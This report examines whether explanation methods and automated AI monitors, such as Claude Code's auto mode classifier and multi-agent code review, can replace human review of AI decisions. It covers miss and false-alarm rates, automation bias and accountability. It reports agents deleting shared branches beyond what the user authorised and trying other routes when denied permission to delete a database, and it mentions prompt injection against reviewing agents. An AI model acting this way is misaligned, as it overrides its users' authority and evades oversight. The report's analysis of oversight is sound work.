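# Explainable AI and automated monitoring as substitutes for human review

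## What human review does, and what might replace it

Human review of an AI system is a person's check of one of its outputs or actions, such as a refused loan, a medical scan that software has marked as normal, or a command that a program is about to run. Organisations that let AI systems decide or act have usually kept someone to make that check. This person is commonly called a human in the loop, meaning someone who must approve an output, or can change it, before it takes effect. Some researchers and companies now argue that explanation methods and automated monitors can do part or all of the checking. An explanation method gives reasons for a model's output, such as the inputs that most affected it. An automated monitor, often a second AI model, inspects a system's outputs, actions, reasoning or internal states and flags or blocks some of them. Whether either can replace a person depends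 on what the person's review was meant to achieve.

### A refused loan and a deleted branch

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for €3,000. A scoring model estimates from her income, debts and payment history how likely she is to repay, and her score falls below the bank's cut-off. The bank's software drafts a refusal and sends the file to a loan officer, who compares the income on file with her payslips. (Dutch rules have required lenders to verify such details on loans of €1,000 or more, according to Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules*.) The income on file is a year old and she now earns more, so the officer corrects it. Her score rises but stays below the cut-off. She has also mentioned that she missed two payments while she was in hospital, and the model had no field for the hospital stay. The officer weighs this, decides that her debts are still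 too high, and signs the refusal.

The revised EU Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for a person to step in when a lender has used automated processing to assess them. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* lists three things consumers can demand to contest the result, which are a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to put their own view, and a review of the assessment and the decision.

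The other case comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from an internal incident log. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs commands for a developer. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase; some exist only on the developer's computer, others on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

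Now suppose the agent has to ask first. A developer who reads the request carefully sees that the command reaches the shared server and that she cannot undo it. She knows that a colleague is still working on one of the matching branches. She refuses and tells the agent to delete only her local copies.

### The reviewer's jobs

In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely specify what the person is for, and that without this nobody can tell whether adding the person has helped. They list nine possible purposes, some of which have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing a system down, preserving a job or showing that somebody did something. Six roles matter in the two cases above: catching errors, supplying missing context, judging exceptions, authorising decisions, taking responsibility and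 hearing objections.

Catching errors is the most familiar function of human review, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price give an example of what can happen without it. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused claimants of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud allegations were mistaken. People probably caught some of the errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still very high.

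Some errors are not visible on the reviewer's screen. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure of Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits caseworkers. Out-of-date data about a citizen causes an error in an automated check, the caseworker does not notice, and an eligible person loses a benefit. Human review fails even though the caseworker has the final say, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

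Missing context is a different problem, since the system may have correctly processed all the information it had. Crootof, Kaminski and Price imagine software that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. A physician who knows the patient would refuse can adjust the estimate, using the same kind of outside knowledge that the developer had about her colleague's branch.

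In exceptional cases, a rule applies but its result looks wrong, even though the reviewer may know nothing that the system does not. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's institutions, gives the example of welfare claims, where an automated system should hand a case to a person when the claimant's circumstances do not fit the predefined criteria. Two conscientious officers could disagree about how to treat a claimant's months in hospital, so there may be no right answer by which to judge either decision.

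Whether an action is authorised does not depend on whether it is right. Deleting old branches may be good housekeeping, but the agent still needs permission from someone entitled to give it. People can give permission in advance for many cases at once, as a bank does when it tells its software to refuse everyone below a certain score. In the branch case, the user had given some permission, but the agent treated it as covering more than it did.

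Someone also has to answer for the outcome. Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept that a reviewer with the power, information, judgment and time to decide may fairly be held responsible. Organisations can also assign responsibility to a person who had none of these, whom the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge". After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, although a confusing navigation system had allowed helmsmen to transfer steering control without knowing it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises the same concern about AI, arguing that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control and that the law should avoid scapegoating the person closest to the failure.

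For an objection to be heard, someone must listen to the affected person and be able to change the decision. The loan applicant has such a person, but the developer's colleague does not, at least until it is too late, because the prompt never appeared on his screen.

A tool can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. In Anthropic's auto mode, software approves or blocks the agent's commands in the user's place. Anthropic looked at dangerous commands that the software had let through and found that in most of them it had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but had misjudged whether the user had authorised the command. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code), the software treated this as permission for a drastic command that the user had never named. Similarly, a printed list of reasons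 might meet the loan applicant's right to an explanation, but it cannot reopen her file.

### Approval, supervision and audit

The timing of a check also limits what it can achieve. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by its place in the chain of cause and effect. Where a system cannot produce a decision without a person's contribution, the person is a gate, and the work stops if they fall asleep. The officer's signature and the developer's permission are gates. Where the system runs by default and a person can step in, the person is a switch. An operator who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard is a switch, because the robots carry on even if the operator falls asleep. Baum and Laux use "human in the loop" only for gates, which is narrower than common usage.

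An audit takes place after decisions have taken effect. Staff who read the week's decisions on a Friday cannot help the applicant whom the bank refused on Monday, but they can change the model's settings for the following week. Even a slow review comes in time if the reviewer can still act before the decision takes effect, as when a bank holds back a day's refusals until someone has gone through them. Baum and Laux also include control that people exercise beforehand. For example, a self-driving car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can set the sensitivity of the braking in advance.

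A person can hold one of these positions without overseeing anything, as when someone whose approval is required clicks "approve" on every case. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than someone who approves cases perfunctorily. Their argument has consequences for European law.

Automated review usually rearranges these human roles and keeps some of them. Under review by exception, a monitor clears most cases and sends the rest to people. An organisation may also draw an audit sample, a random selection of cases for people to check afterwards, including ones the monitor cleared.

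### Explanation methods

Four types recur in the debate, and the loan can serve to illustrate them (the figures are invented):

- Feature attribution gives each input a score for its effect on the output, for example by altering inputs and recording how the output changes. Her debts took 40 points off her score and her income added 15.
- A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the result. With monthly repayments €200 lower, she would have got the loan.
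- An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation, so that no separate explanation is necessary. A scorecard that adds points for income and subtracts them for debts is one.
- A language model can write out its own reasons. Text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts is its chain of thought; it can also produce a justification afterwards.

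For review, the most important quality of an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the output. An interpretable model's explanations are faithful by construction. Other explanations may or may not be faithful in any given case, since a language model can write a sensible paragraph about an applicant's debts when something else caused the refusal. People also give unfaithful explanations. Crootof, Kaminski and Price observe that a reviewer who does not understand the basis of an algorithm's recommendation can only rationalise it after the fact.

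An explanation cannot block a decision unless somebody reads it and acts on it. It can shorten the officer's investigation or let the applicant conduct her own, but it does not make the decision. The EDPS is also concerned that explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal when a case is beyond its capabilities, which is when a reviewer most needs to know.

### Automated monitors

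Automated monitors can check a model's outputs and actions without a human reading them. The simplest use fixed rules, such as a list of permitted commands or a ban on sending passwords outside the company. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable. An AI reviewer is a language model that receives a policy in ordinary words and judges whether it allows a given output or action. Other monitors check the model's chain of thought for signs of a bad plan. Activation probes are small classifiers that check the numerical states inside the model for a property such as deception.

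Products such as Anthropic's auto mode combine these methods. In auto mode, a fixed list allows actions that can only read or search. Edits inside the project folder are also allowed, because the developer can inspect them later in the project's version history. Most other actions, including the branch deletion, go to a language model with written instructions, which Anthropic calls a classifier and this report calls an AI reviewer. The model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the commands it flagged. It would block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the command destructive. A separate scan checks web pages and files for planted instructions that might hijack the agent. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and consults the user.

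The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own prose, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. As a result, it could pass a harmless-looking command with a bad intention behind it, which a monitor of the chain of thought might catch. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. Its product page, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous or the software lacks context about the environment, problems that fall under human review's jobs of authorising actions and supplying context.

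### Miss rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

Any reviewer, human or automated, can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful or wrong outputs that the reviewer lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer flags. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful or wrong before review. The table applies these rates to 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous.

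| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or wrong (100) | 83 caught | 17 missed |
| Acceptable (9,900) | 40 false alarms | 9,860 correctly cleared |

The miss rate here is 17 in 100, or 17%, and the false-alarm rate is 40 in 9,900, or about 0.4%. Anthropic published both rates for auto mode. The first comes from only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, and the second from 10,000 ordinary actions. The 1% base rate is assumed to keep the arithmetic easy.

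Lowering one error rate tends to raise the other. In Anthropic's tests, the quick pass alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the slower second check removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous commands through.

How likely a flag is to be right depends on the base rate of dangerous commands. In the table, about one flag in three is a false alarm. If only 10 of the 10,000 commands were dangerous, the same reviewer would catch about 8 of them and still raise 40 false alarms, so five flags in six would be wrong. A person who had to check every flag would soon come to expect false alarms. Michigan's 44% is likewise the share of fraud accusations that were mistaken, which depends on how common fraud was. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest claimants whom the agency accused, would almost certainly be much lower.

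These measures are suited to assessing how well errors are caught, where someone can eventually establish the right answer. They count each miss equally regardless of severity, so a lost branch counts the same as a leaked password. They also don't measure whether the applicant got a hearing.

### Actual review and careful review

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission checks, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who examines each command with care. Most users may belong to neither group. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a study in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode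 blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a product to promote, but the study compares the software with what people do at the prompt, which is often very different from what a policy document assumes. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Automated review should therefore be compared both with the human review that an organisation actually performs, however rushed or habitual, and with careful human review. The EDPS offers a usable standard for careful review. It takes four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer has the means to intervene, the relevant information, the authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It then adds a fifth, enough time. Poland's employment service fell well short of this standard between 2014 and 2019,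 when its advisers could in principle override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support. The advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A monitor that outperformed those advisers might be worth having, but its better performance would not show whether the service could have done better by giving them time, training and permission to disagree.

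## Four positions on replacing human review

Advocates of replacement would let AI agents do routine checks on their own. Others prefer review by exception, in which people check only the uncertain or high-stakes cases. Defenders of human review argue that people bring context and independence, and that some decisions call for a responsible human judge. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, objects to relying on a human reviewer at all and would require institutions to justify a system before using it.

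Much of the recent argument concerns software, because coding agents now produce changes faster than colleagues can read them.

### Replacement

In code review, a developer reads a colleague's change to a program before it merges into the shared code. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents have made this unnecessary for most changes. He takes four goals of review from a study of Microsoft developers by Bacchelli and Bird: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, passing on knowledge, and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. He adds security as a fifth and claims that agents can serve all five at lower cost.

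His argument about defects starts with the weaknesses of human reviewers. Czerwonka and colleagues, also writing about Microsoft, concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors. Reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of a change. An agent can read the whole file, the tests, the project's history and its documentation together, trace how data moves through the program, write a fix and run the tests. It can do this for every change and at any hour.

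Style is the easiest goal to hand over, since formatting tools already enforce layout and agents can do the same for naming and documentation. On security, Monperrus concedes that coding assistants introduce known kinds of vulnerability, but he holds that the same models can search for them more systematically than a developer making an ad hoc check. To pass on knowledge, agents can write explanations and update the documentation whenever a change merges, which he considers more reliable than what a busy colleague happens to mention in a comment.

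Monperrus offers no separate argument that agents can maintain team awareness. He admits that teams risk losing some of the informal conversations in which colleagues pick up unwritten knowledge, and he recommends pair programming and mentoring to compensate. Both are activities between people, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents can serve every goal.

Monperrus next criticises the arrangement that he says most organisations adopt first, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. He thinks it gives no real assurance, because an agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines containing subtle errors that a reviewer is unlikely to see. Since the tests pass and proper scrutiny would take too long, the reviewer approves the code. Monperrus also thinks the arrangement doesn't scale. Developers with agents submit more changes while reviewers' hours stay the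 same, so the queue grows and people review under time pressure, which weakens the assurance further.

Finally, Monperrus believes that human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, according to research he cites, and authors often wait more than a day for useful comments. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain that only a person would find, but an hour of a person's reading costs as much as before.

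He therefore wants an independent agent to review agents' code, and people to step in when the agents report uncertainty or a change crosses a risk threshold. People would still handle high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility. Small features, bug fixes and updates to outside libraries would need only an agent's approval. In a longer draft of *The End of Code Review*, a person approves a structured summary of what the agents agreed, without reading the code.

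Monperrus makes a stronger case against human reviewers than for automated ones. He reports no new experiment, and his main evidence of agents' ability comes from SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The best agents went from solving under 2% of these problems to more than 70% in about two years. Solving one means writing a change that passes the project's tests, which is a different skill from noticing what is wrong with a change that already passes, as a reviewer must. The studies he cites on review date from 2022 and 2023 and largely examine which kinds of defect models detect and how good their comments are. The longer draft lists comparing agents with people at finding defects as future research, so his claim about costs rests on an estimate.

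He also answers objections, the most serious being shared blind spots. If one family of models both writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may miss the same mistakes the writer tends to make. These are correlated errors, mistakes that two reviewers, or a system and its reviewer, make together more often than they would by chance. Monperrus proposes requiring agreement among several agents, possibly built on different models, and using specialised models for security. He has no full answer to prompt injection, an attack that does not work on human readers, in which someone hides instructions in the submitted code telling the reviewing agent to approve it. Another objection is that agents cannot judge architecture or ethics. He replies that reading individual changes was never the right way to judge either, and that teams should use design reviews, requirements and monitoring after release.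 A team without those processes would miss the problems its reviewers had been catching.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, also distrusts human approval, but his reason is that people get worse at it with repetition. He made the argument to The Register in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* summarises it. He borrows the idea of normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes ordinary practice. A new nurse, for example, responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false alarms she responds to fewer and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Users approved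 97% of Claude Code's prompts, which fits this account, although most of those commands were probably harmless.

Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". The person who deploys an agent answers for what it does, and CXM's *Big Tech is Increasingly Moving Beyond 'Human in the Loop'* (2026) quotes him accepting responsibility for an outage caused by his own agent's script. At Amazon each agent has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted and on whose behalf. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software generates narrower permissions for each task. None of this is foolproof. Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, keep trying to delete and recreate it, and look for another way if they lack permission. He has had much better results when he also tells the agent that the deletion would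 disrupt a live service.

His argument shows at most that repeated approval is a poor safeguard, not that an AI reviewer would judge better. It leads him towards limits on agents and clear ownership, whereas Monperrus wants more agents to do the reading.

Armin Ronacher, a programmer quoted on Willison's weblog (2026), makes an argument that answers Monperrus's point about knowledge. Before agents, a developer who wanted to change a colleague's storage system had to read the code, ask questions and perhaps negotiate with another team. Ronacher grants that much of this was waste, but says some of it was how developers passed on their understanding and found out whether they still agreed. An explanation generated on demand can tell a developer how the code works, but two developers can each read one without discovering that they disagree.

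Amazon's own practice complicates Brandwine's argument. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes internal Amazon documents that pointed to a trend of incidents tied to AI-assisted changes. The incidents had consequences including lost orders, and the company added reviews by senior engineers. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The episode shows what one company did under pressure but gives little evidence of whether the extra reviews worked. Still, a senior engineer might well have known that the wiki was out of date.

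### Review by exception

Supporters of review by exception accept much of this criticism of human reviewers. They reason that changes differ in risk, that software can sort them well enough, and that people will do better work on a few cases than on a long queue. The approach also requires that errors among the cleared cases be easy to undo. Anthropic had a practical motive too. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer grew 200% in a year, and that customers say many pull requests are only skimmed. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* assigns style, bugs and tests to its model Claude and leaves people to review where expert knowledge of the subject matters.

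*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post co-written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. Anthropic's main code repository took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 in September, and Claude Code's separate repository is under similar pressure. The team thinks that asking whether a person read the code is an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. It wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in incidents or in reverts, which are merged changes that engineers have to undo.

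A change goes through several checks. Before the author proposes it, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change from a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. Findings with enough votes appear as comments, and each blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or gives a reason for closing the comment. A separate security review and the required tests can also block it. A classifier then reads the change and assigns a risk level, which sets how many people must approve. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the post, gives these levels:

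| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions behind a switch | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes; sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and the model's standing instructions | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can trigger human review even when the risk level would not. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, behind a switch that engineers can turn off without releasing new code. Under the motto "You land it, you own it", whoever merges a small or medium change is normally expected to fix it if it fails.

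The makers of Claude Code are more cautious than Monperrus. They still ask for one person's approval on an ordinary product change, whereas he would let an agent approve small features and bug fixes on its own.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by about a fifth. The lower share is encouraging, but it reflects only faults that somebody noticed, and engineers can deal with some of those by turning off a switch or adding a fix instead of reverting the change. Comparing June with September also cannot separate the effect of the review process from that of a better model or a larger share of trivial changes.

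One episode from the team's records is relevant to Monperrus's description of agent reviews as "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same result. A change to an internal tool went through more than fifty rounds of review and repair overnight. Engineers examined the lines that the AI reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59% had been there since the first round, so the reviewer had been finding old bugs a few at a time. The team changed its rules for repeat reviews, and the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%.

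A reviewer can pass more changes by finding fewer bugs, so the team also measures how many known bugs the reviewer catches. The test set comes from changes that caused incidents or needed reverting, so it omits bugs nobody noticed. The team does not yet have a circuit breaker, a control that would require more approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they allow more merges without human review.

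Anthropic has been more careful with its customers' code. In October its Code Review product posted findings and left approval to people. In November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), the company released a test version of Claude Approvals, which can approve routine changes under a policy the customer's team writes. Anthropic recommends that most customers run it in observe-only mode before requiring its approval for merging. Anthropic's customer guide, *ai in the pr review loop*, calls for approval by the person responsible for the code, who should consider whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

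The most direct reply to the Claude Code team is *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a post on a developer's personal blog (paddo, 2026). It calls the team's process a good one but points out that every reviewer in it is Claude. The developer's own logs recorded 51 reviews by a second model of changes that Claude had already passed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. One developer's logs cannot establish a general rate, and they support adding a different model at least as much as adding a person. But they do expose a weakness in sorting changes by risk. If Claude writes a faulty change, Claude's reviewers pass it and the classifier rates it as low-risk, no person checks it before it merges.

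Another difficulty is that the people who receive the exceptions may not know the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlighted the team's statement that no member has a complete picture of the code. The team considers this unnecessary because anyone can ask Claude to explain a part of the code and get an answer in minutes. But the cases that reach a person should be the hardest ones, and that person may have to judge them in code she has never read, using an explanation from the model that wrote it.

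### Retained human review

Some people would keep a human reviewer on every decision of a given kind. They can accept that reviewers tire and miss things, but they claim that a person contributes something a monitor cannot, even when the monitor is more accurate on average.

One such contribution is knowledge that the system lacks. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, drawing on Business Insider, reports that warehouse managers repeatedly overrode software that decided how many workers each area needed. The managers said the software moved people out of areas that urgently needed them and did not account for individual workers' skills. Amazon's spokespeople replied that these were the experiences of a few managers. The company concluded that the software could not deliver its expected benefits if managers ignored it, and plans tighter controls on overrides.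 It is hard to tell who was right. The managers had information that the software lacked, but each also wanted enough workers for their own area, and their constant overrides prevented a fair test of the software.

Another argument for human review is independence. A second check is most useful when the checker makes different mistakes from whoever did the work, and a person with her own training and experience is more likely to do so than another copy of the same model. Monperrus partly concedes this when he recommends reviewers built on different models, but defenders of human review doubt that models with similar training differ enough.

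The argument from responsibility holds that a person should make decisions that take something important away from someone, such as a benefit or access to credit, however well a monitor scores. The loan applicant can explain her months in hospital to an officer who may change his mind, can give her his reasons and can lose his job if he is careless. Brandwine himself observes that people fear losing their jobs or going to jail and that agents do not. The argument assumes that people in the applicant's position are owed a judge who can understand their circumstances and answer for the result, and that no monitor can do both. It applies much better to refused loans than to corrected documentation, and it does not support review by someone without the time or power to change anything.

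The claim of independence has met the most direct challenge. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes a controlled study in which researchers gave online workers subjective labelling tasks, with or without a model's suggested answers. The suggestions made the workers more confident and pulled their choices towards the model's, but did not make them faster. When the researchers then tested the same model against these human-approved answers, its score rose artificially. A loan officer who sees the model's "refuse" before reading a file may be influenced in much the same way. She could record her own view first, but that would take up much of the time automation had saved.

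Reviewers may also disagree about what they are checking. The same article describes a hypothetical public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Adding another reviewer does not settle which standard is right.

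The Next Web reports that IBM called for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". That person would be what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", and adding one may make an organisation less accountable.

### Safeguards on the whole system

Green's argument is about that kind of shift in blame. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, or require meaningful human input.

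All of these policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, and Green finds little evidence that they can. In the research he reviews, people have trouble judging the quality of an algorithm's output, and they both follow bad advice and override good advice. Letting officials disagree with an algorithm therefore does not ensure that they will do so in the right cases. Poland's employment advisers had the right to disagree but little chance to use it.

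Green therefore concludes that requiring human oversight can make a flawed or controversial algorithm look acceptable, because a person appears to be there to correct it. An agency may then adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to reject. If the tool harms people, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who had the final say. The policy then contributes to the harm it was meant to prevent and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

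He proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main form of regulation. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision. If it planned to rely on human overseers, it would need empirical evidence that they could do the job. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, would have had to defend its fraud-detection system before accusing anyone. A trial on past claims could have revealed an error rate like the 93% that auditors later found.

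Green's proposal still allows human review, but only once that review has been shown to work. A vendor could no longer answer doubts about accuracy just by promising that a caseworker will check every result.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now recommends an approach that looks similar in engineering terms. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* reports a November 2026 post in which Garman argued that engineers should build systems whose outcomes stay under control whatever model runs inside them. He wrote that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge* quotes Marc Brooker, an AWS vice-president, on keeping people "on the loop", where managers define in advance what agents may do and which data they may use. Green would presumably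 welcome these limits, but under the AWS approach each company sets its own, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the system should exist.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price's list of reviewers' roles is the most direct reply to Green. The research he relies on is mainly about whether people make decisions more accurate. An official whose role is to hear objections may still be needed even if she fails to catch the algorithm's errors. Advance approval is also based on a system's expected performance, and even a well-tested system will get some cases wrong. The applicant whose hospital stay has no field in the model needs someone who can reopen her file, which a public hearing held a year earlier will not do. Green could answer that the agency should have to provide for such appeals before it gets approval. That would restore human review for contested cases, and the agency would still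 need evidence that its appeal officers can correct mistakes.

Systems also change after approval, and repeating the whole procedure for every update would be slow. This matters less for a benefits formula that an agency revises once a year than for software that changes daily. A reviewing body that receives frequent updates could also start to approve them out of habit, as Brandwine's tired reviewers do.

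### The questions on which they part

The disagreements come down to five questions.

- How well do people review, and could they do better? Monperrus and Brandwine treat poor review as the normal result of volume and repetition. A defender of human review can blame short deadlines and weak authority, which an employer could change. Green would make the institution prove that its reviewers are effective. Measurements taken only under bad conditions cannot decide between them.

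- Do explanations help a person find errors? Monperrus and the Claude Code team rely on them to replace knowledge that developers used to gain from reading code and talking to each other. This works only if the explanations are faithful and people can use them to notice mistakes. An applicant may need an explanation to contest a decision even if it does nothing for the reviewer's accuracy.

- Which errors do monitors miss? A monitor with a low overall miss rate may still share the blind spots of the system it checks. Both replacement and review by exception need the misses to be rare, or at least cheap to repair, among the cases that no person sees. Whether a different model provides enough independence is a matter for testing, and so is whether a person does.

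- Can anyone count the misses once people stop looking? The Claude Code team watches reverts and incidents, which suits faults that eventually make themselves known. A wrongly refused benefit may never come to light if the claimant gives up. Without some check on the cleared cases, an organisation cannot tell a monitor that misses little from one whose misses nobody has found.

- Who answers for a decision that nobody read? Brandwine names the person who deployed the agent, and the Claude Code team usually expects whoever merged the change to fix it. Green looks to the institution that adopted the system. For someone who believes that the affected person is owed a human judge, none of these is enough, because each assigns responsibility for the outcome without anyone having considered the case. In some fields the law limits which of these answers an organisation may choose.

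## How well people catch an AI system's errors

The evidence on human reviewers predates the debate about AI agents. The earliest comes from chemical plants and cockpits, where engineers had automated the routine work and left an operator to watch for faults.

### Why a mostly correct system is hard to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the tasks he could not work out how to automate. One of these is monitoring the automatic system. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concluded that people cannot watch for unlikely faults, so an alarm has to do it, which leaves the question of who notices when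 the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's other argument applies even to an operator who never tires. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, the operator cannot repeat its calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that if people must check the details, the computer has to use methods and a speed that they can follow, even when this is less efficient. A credit scorecard that adds and subtracts points meets that condition, but a coding agent that rewrites hundreds of lines in a few minutes works too fast for people to follow.

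Bainbridge also noticed that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no such preparation, and neither does someone who receives an occasional difficult case under review by exception.

Her account only partly applies to reviewing AI. Her operators watched a display, whereas a loan officer receives one file at a time and has to sign it, so the officer at least knows there is a case to decide. But the general problem has persisted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited three fields that depend on technology and concluded that reliability and speed had improved while the ironies remained.

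Reviewers also have little reason to look closely when errors are rare. If a system is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves everything will be right just as often, will finish earlier than a careful colleague, and may never hear about the one error. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

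The same researchers then watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, contained a defect that made the checks fail, or contained a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. They had usually done some checking, but either ran generic checks that produced no useful evidence or misread evidence of the defect, so a manager looking at a log of their activity might well have thought them diligent.

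### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias leads people to make errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. Much of the experimental research has focused on errors of commission because researchers can easily plant wrong advice.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran one of the clearest experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for every image and believed that it came from a new AI product, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often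 the radiologists gave the correct category:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to mislead less experienced radiologists, but in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, he called the effect on highly experienced ones surprising.

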